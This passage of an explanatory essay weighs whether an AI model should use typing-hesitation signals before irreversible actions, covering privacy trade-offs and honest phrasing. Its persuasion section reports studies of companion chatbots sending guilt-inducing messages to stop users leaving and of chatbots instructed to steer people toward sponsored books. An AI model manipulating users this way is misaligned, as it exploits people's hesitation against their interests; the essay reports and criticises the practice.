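- For everyone else, it must cost more than 10 / 0.04 = 250 seconds, or about four minutes.

If a mistake would take less than 36 seconds to put right, the assistant should just act. If it would take more than four minutes, the assistant should ask everyone, whether or not the detector flagged them. The detector changes the decision only between those limits, as with a calendar invitation that takes two minutes to withdraw and explain. If the question revealed reluctance only half the time, both limits would double, to just over one minute and just over eight.

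An unwanted resignation is far worse than losing eight minutes, so the assistant should confirm before sending the letter even if the user answers instantly. The 45-second wait makes no difference to that decision. Asking wastes ten seconds if the user paused to take a phone call, but a user who paused out of doubt may lose a job if the assistant doesn't ask.

The assistant could also hold the letter for ten minutes with a visible "Cancel" button. Users who realise their mistake in time could then easily correct it, and the assistant would need no information about how they typed. Confirmations lose their value if they appear before every trivial step, because people learn to click through them. An assistant should save them for actions that are hard to reverse.

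### Options that use a little data

For decisions in the middle range, a developer might still want some sign of hesitation. The table compares four ways to get one, using the five levels of detail set out earlier, from message timestamps (1) to a log of every keystroke (5).

| Option | Level needed | What it could detect | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded message times | 1 | A return after hours or days | Roughly when the user is active |
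| Summary computed on the user's device | 2 or 3 | An unusual wait or heavy rewriting | The summary, if the device sends it, and habits stored on the device |
| A signal the user chooses to send | None | Doubts the user recognises and wants to share | Whatever the user shares |
| Deletion after each reply | Any | Whatever that level allows, for one message | Everything until deletion, and any conclusion that appears in the reply |

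Times rounded to the minute are too coarse to show a 45-second wait. A question at 22:41 and an answer at 22:42 could be one second apart or almost two minutes. But if the user closed the laptop and typed "ok yes" the next morning, even times rounded to the hour would show the gap, and the assistant could ask whether the plan still stands. Arrival times are normally available to the server anyway, so passing the model a rounded time needn't create a new record.

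A summary computed on the device can be more sensitive to hesitation while revealing less. The app could compare the 45 seconds with the user's usual five seconds, or register that the user deleted 14 of 20 characters, and send only the words "slower than usual". It could even send nothing and display the confirmation box itself, since comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model.

A crude summary of a user's typing may be enough, as it nearly was for guessing expertise in the *ExPerT* experiments. Leaving out the keys from deleted openings also raised the error in those experiments by only about 1%. Nobody has shown that the same holds for reluctance, where a deleted opening such as "I'm not sure I" might matter more. The researchers recommend exploring on-device processing, which would reduce the privacy risk but not the risk of bias, because a slow typist would still get more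 confirmation boxes.

The app could put a "Not sure yet" button next to the text box. Users who press it tell the assistant that they are unsure, which a key log could not establish, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. But people who agree because they feel hurried may not press it.

Deleting the timings limits how long a company keeps them, but not what it collects. Afterwards, the chatbot can't compare a new pause with the user's usual ones unless the company keeps an average. If the assistant replies "You seem unsure about resigning", that sentence also stays in the chat history after the timings are gone. A neutral reply, such as asking whether to send the draft or keep it, leaves no record of the hesitation.

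### Could the same signal help a chatbot to persuade?

Software that notices a user hesitating could offer time to think or press harder, just as a salesperson could. A company that earns money when users say yes has a reason to make its software press harder. A goodbye is a comparable sign, and some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, already respond to it by pressing the user to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that six of these apps answered 37% of 1,200 simulated goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity in the chat after a goodbye by up to 14 times.

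Even a considerate question can lead to pressure. In *Never say never* (2026), a language model played an agent encouraging a patient to attend physiotherapy. It often asked why the patient was reluctant, and in 13 of 14 generated dialogues it argued for the benefits. Encouragement may be appropriate for physiotherapy, but an assistant selling subscriptions could use the same method.

Chatbots can persuade people without timing data. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote them. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, they did so 26.8% of the time, which was not significantly higher than with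 search. The instruction to persuade therefore mattered much more than the conversational format. Withholding timing data wouldn't prevent manipulation, but the data could still be harmful, because a persuasive chatbot could use it to decide when to push.

Companies could also tell users what the system does, but the book experiment gives little support for relying on disclosure. When Salvi and colleagues warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning.

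Limiting how the signal is used is more promising. If the app responds to hesitation only by displaying a fixed confirmation box, and never passes the signal to the model or the company, the model can't adapt its arguments to the hesitation. Outsiders could check part of this by watching what the app transmits. If the model receives the signal, the developer could forbid it to add new arguments for going ahead, and could test the rule by comparing how often hesitant users agree when the model receives the signal and when it doesn't. More agreement with the signal would be a reason to read the conversations, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, because the assistant may have settled a real worry.

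### What a text-only model can honestly say

If a chatbot asks whether to send a letter and receives only the text "ok yes", it can acknowledge that the user has agreed, point out that sending the letter will be hard to undo, and offer to keep a draft instead. It shouldn't say "I noticed you hesitated", because it received no timing information, or "You seem certain", because two words of consent don't establish that.

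If the user asks whether the chatbot noticed the wait, it could accurately answer, "No. I received your words, but not how long you took or anything you deleted." It shouldn't add that nobody recorded these things, because the app may log them without passing them to the model. If the software supplies a message time, the model can mention the delay but not the reason for it.

The chatbot can raise hesitation more openly when it appears in the user's words. If the user writes "I suppose so", it can quote that phrase and ask whether they would rather wait. The user can see what the question is based on and easily reply that they always write like that.
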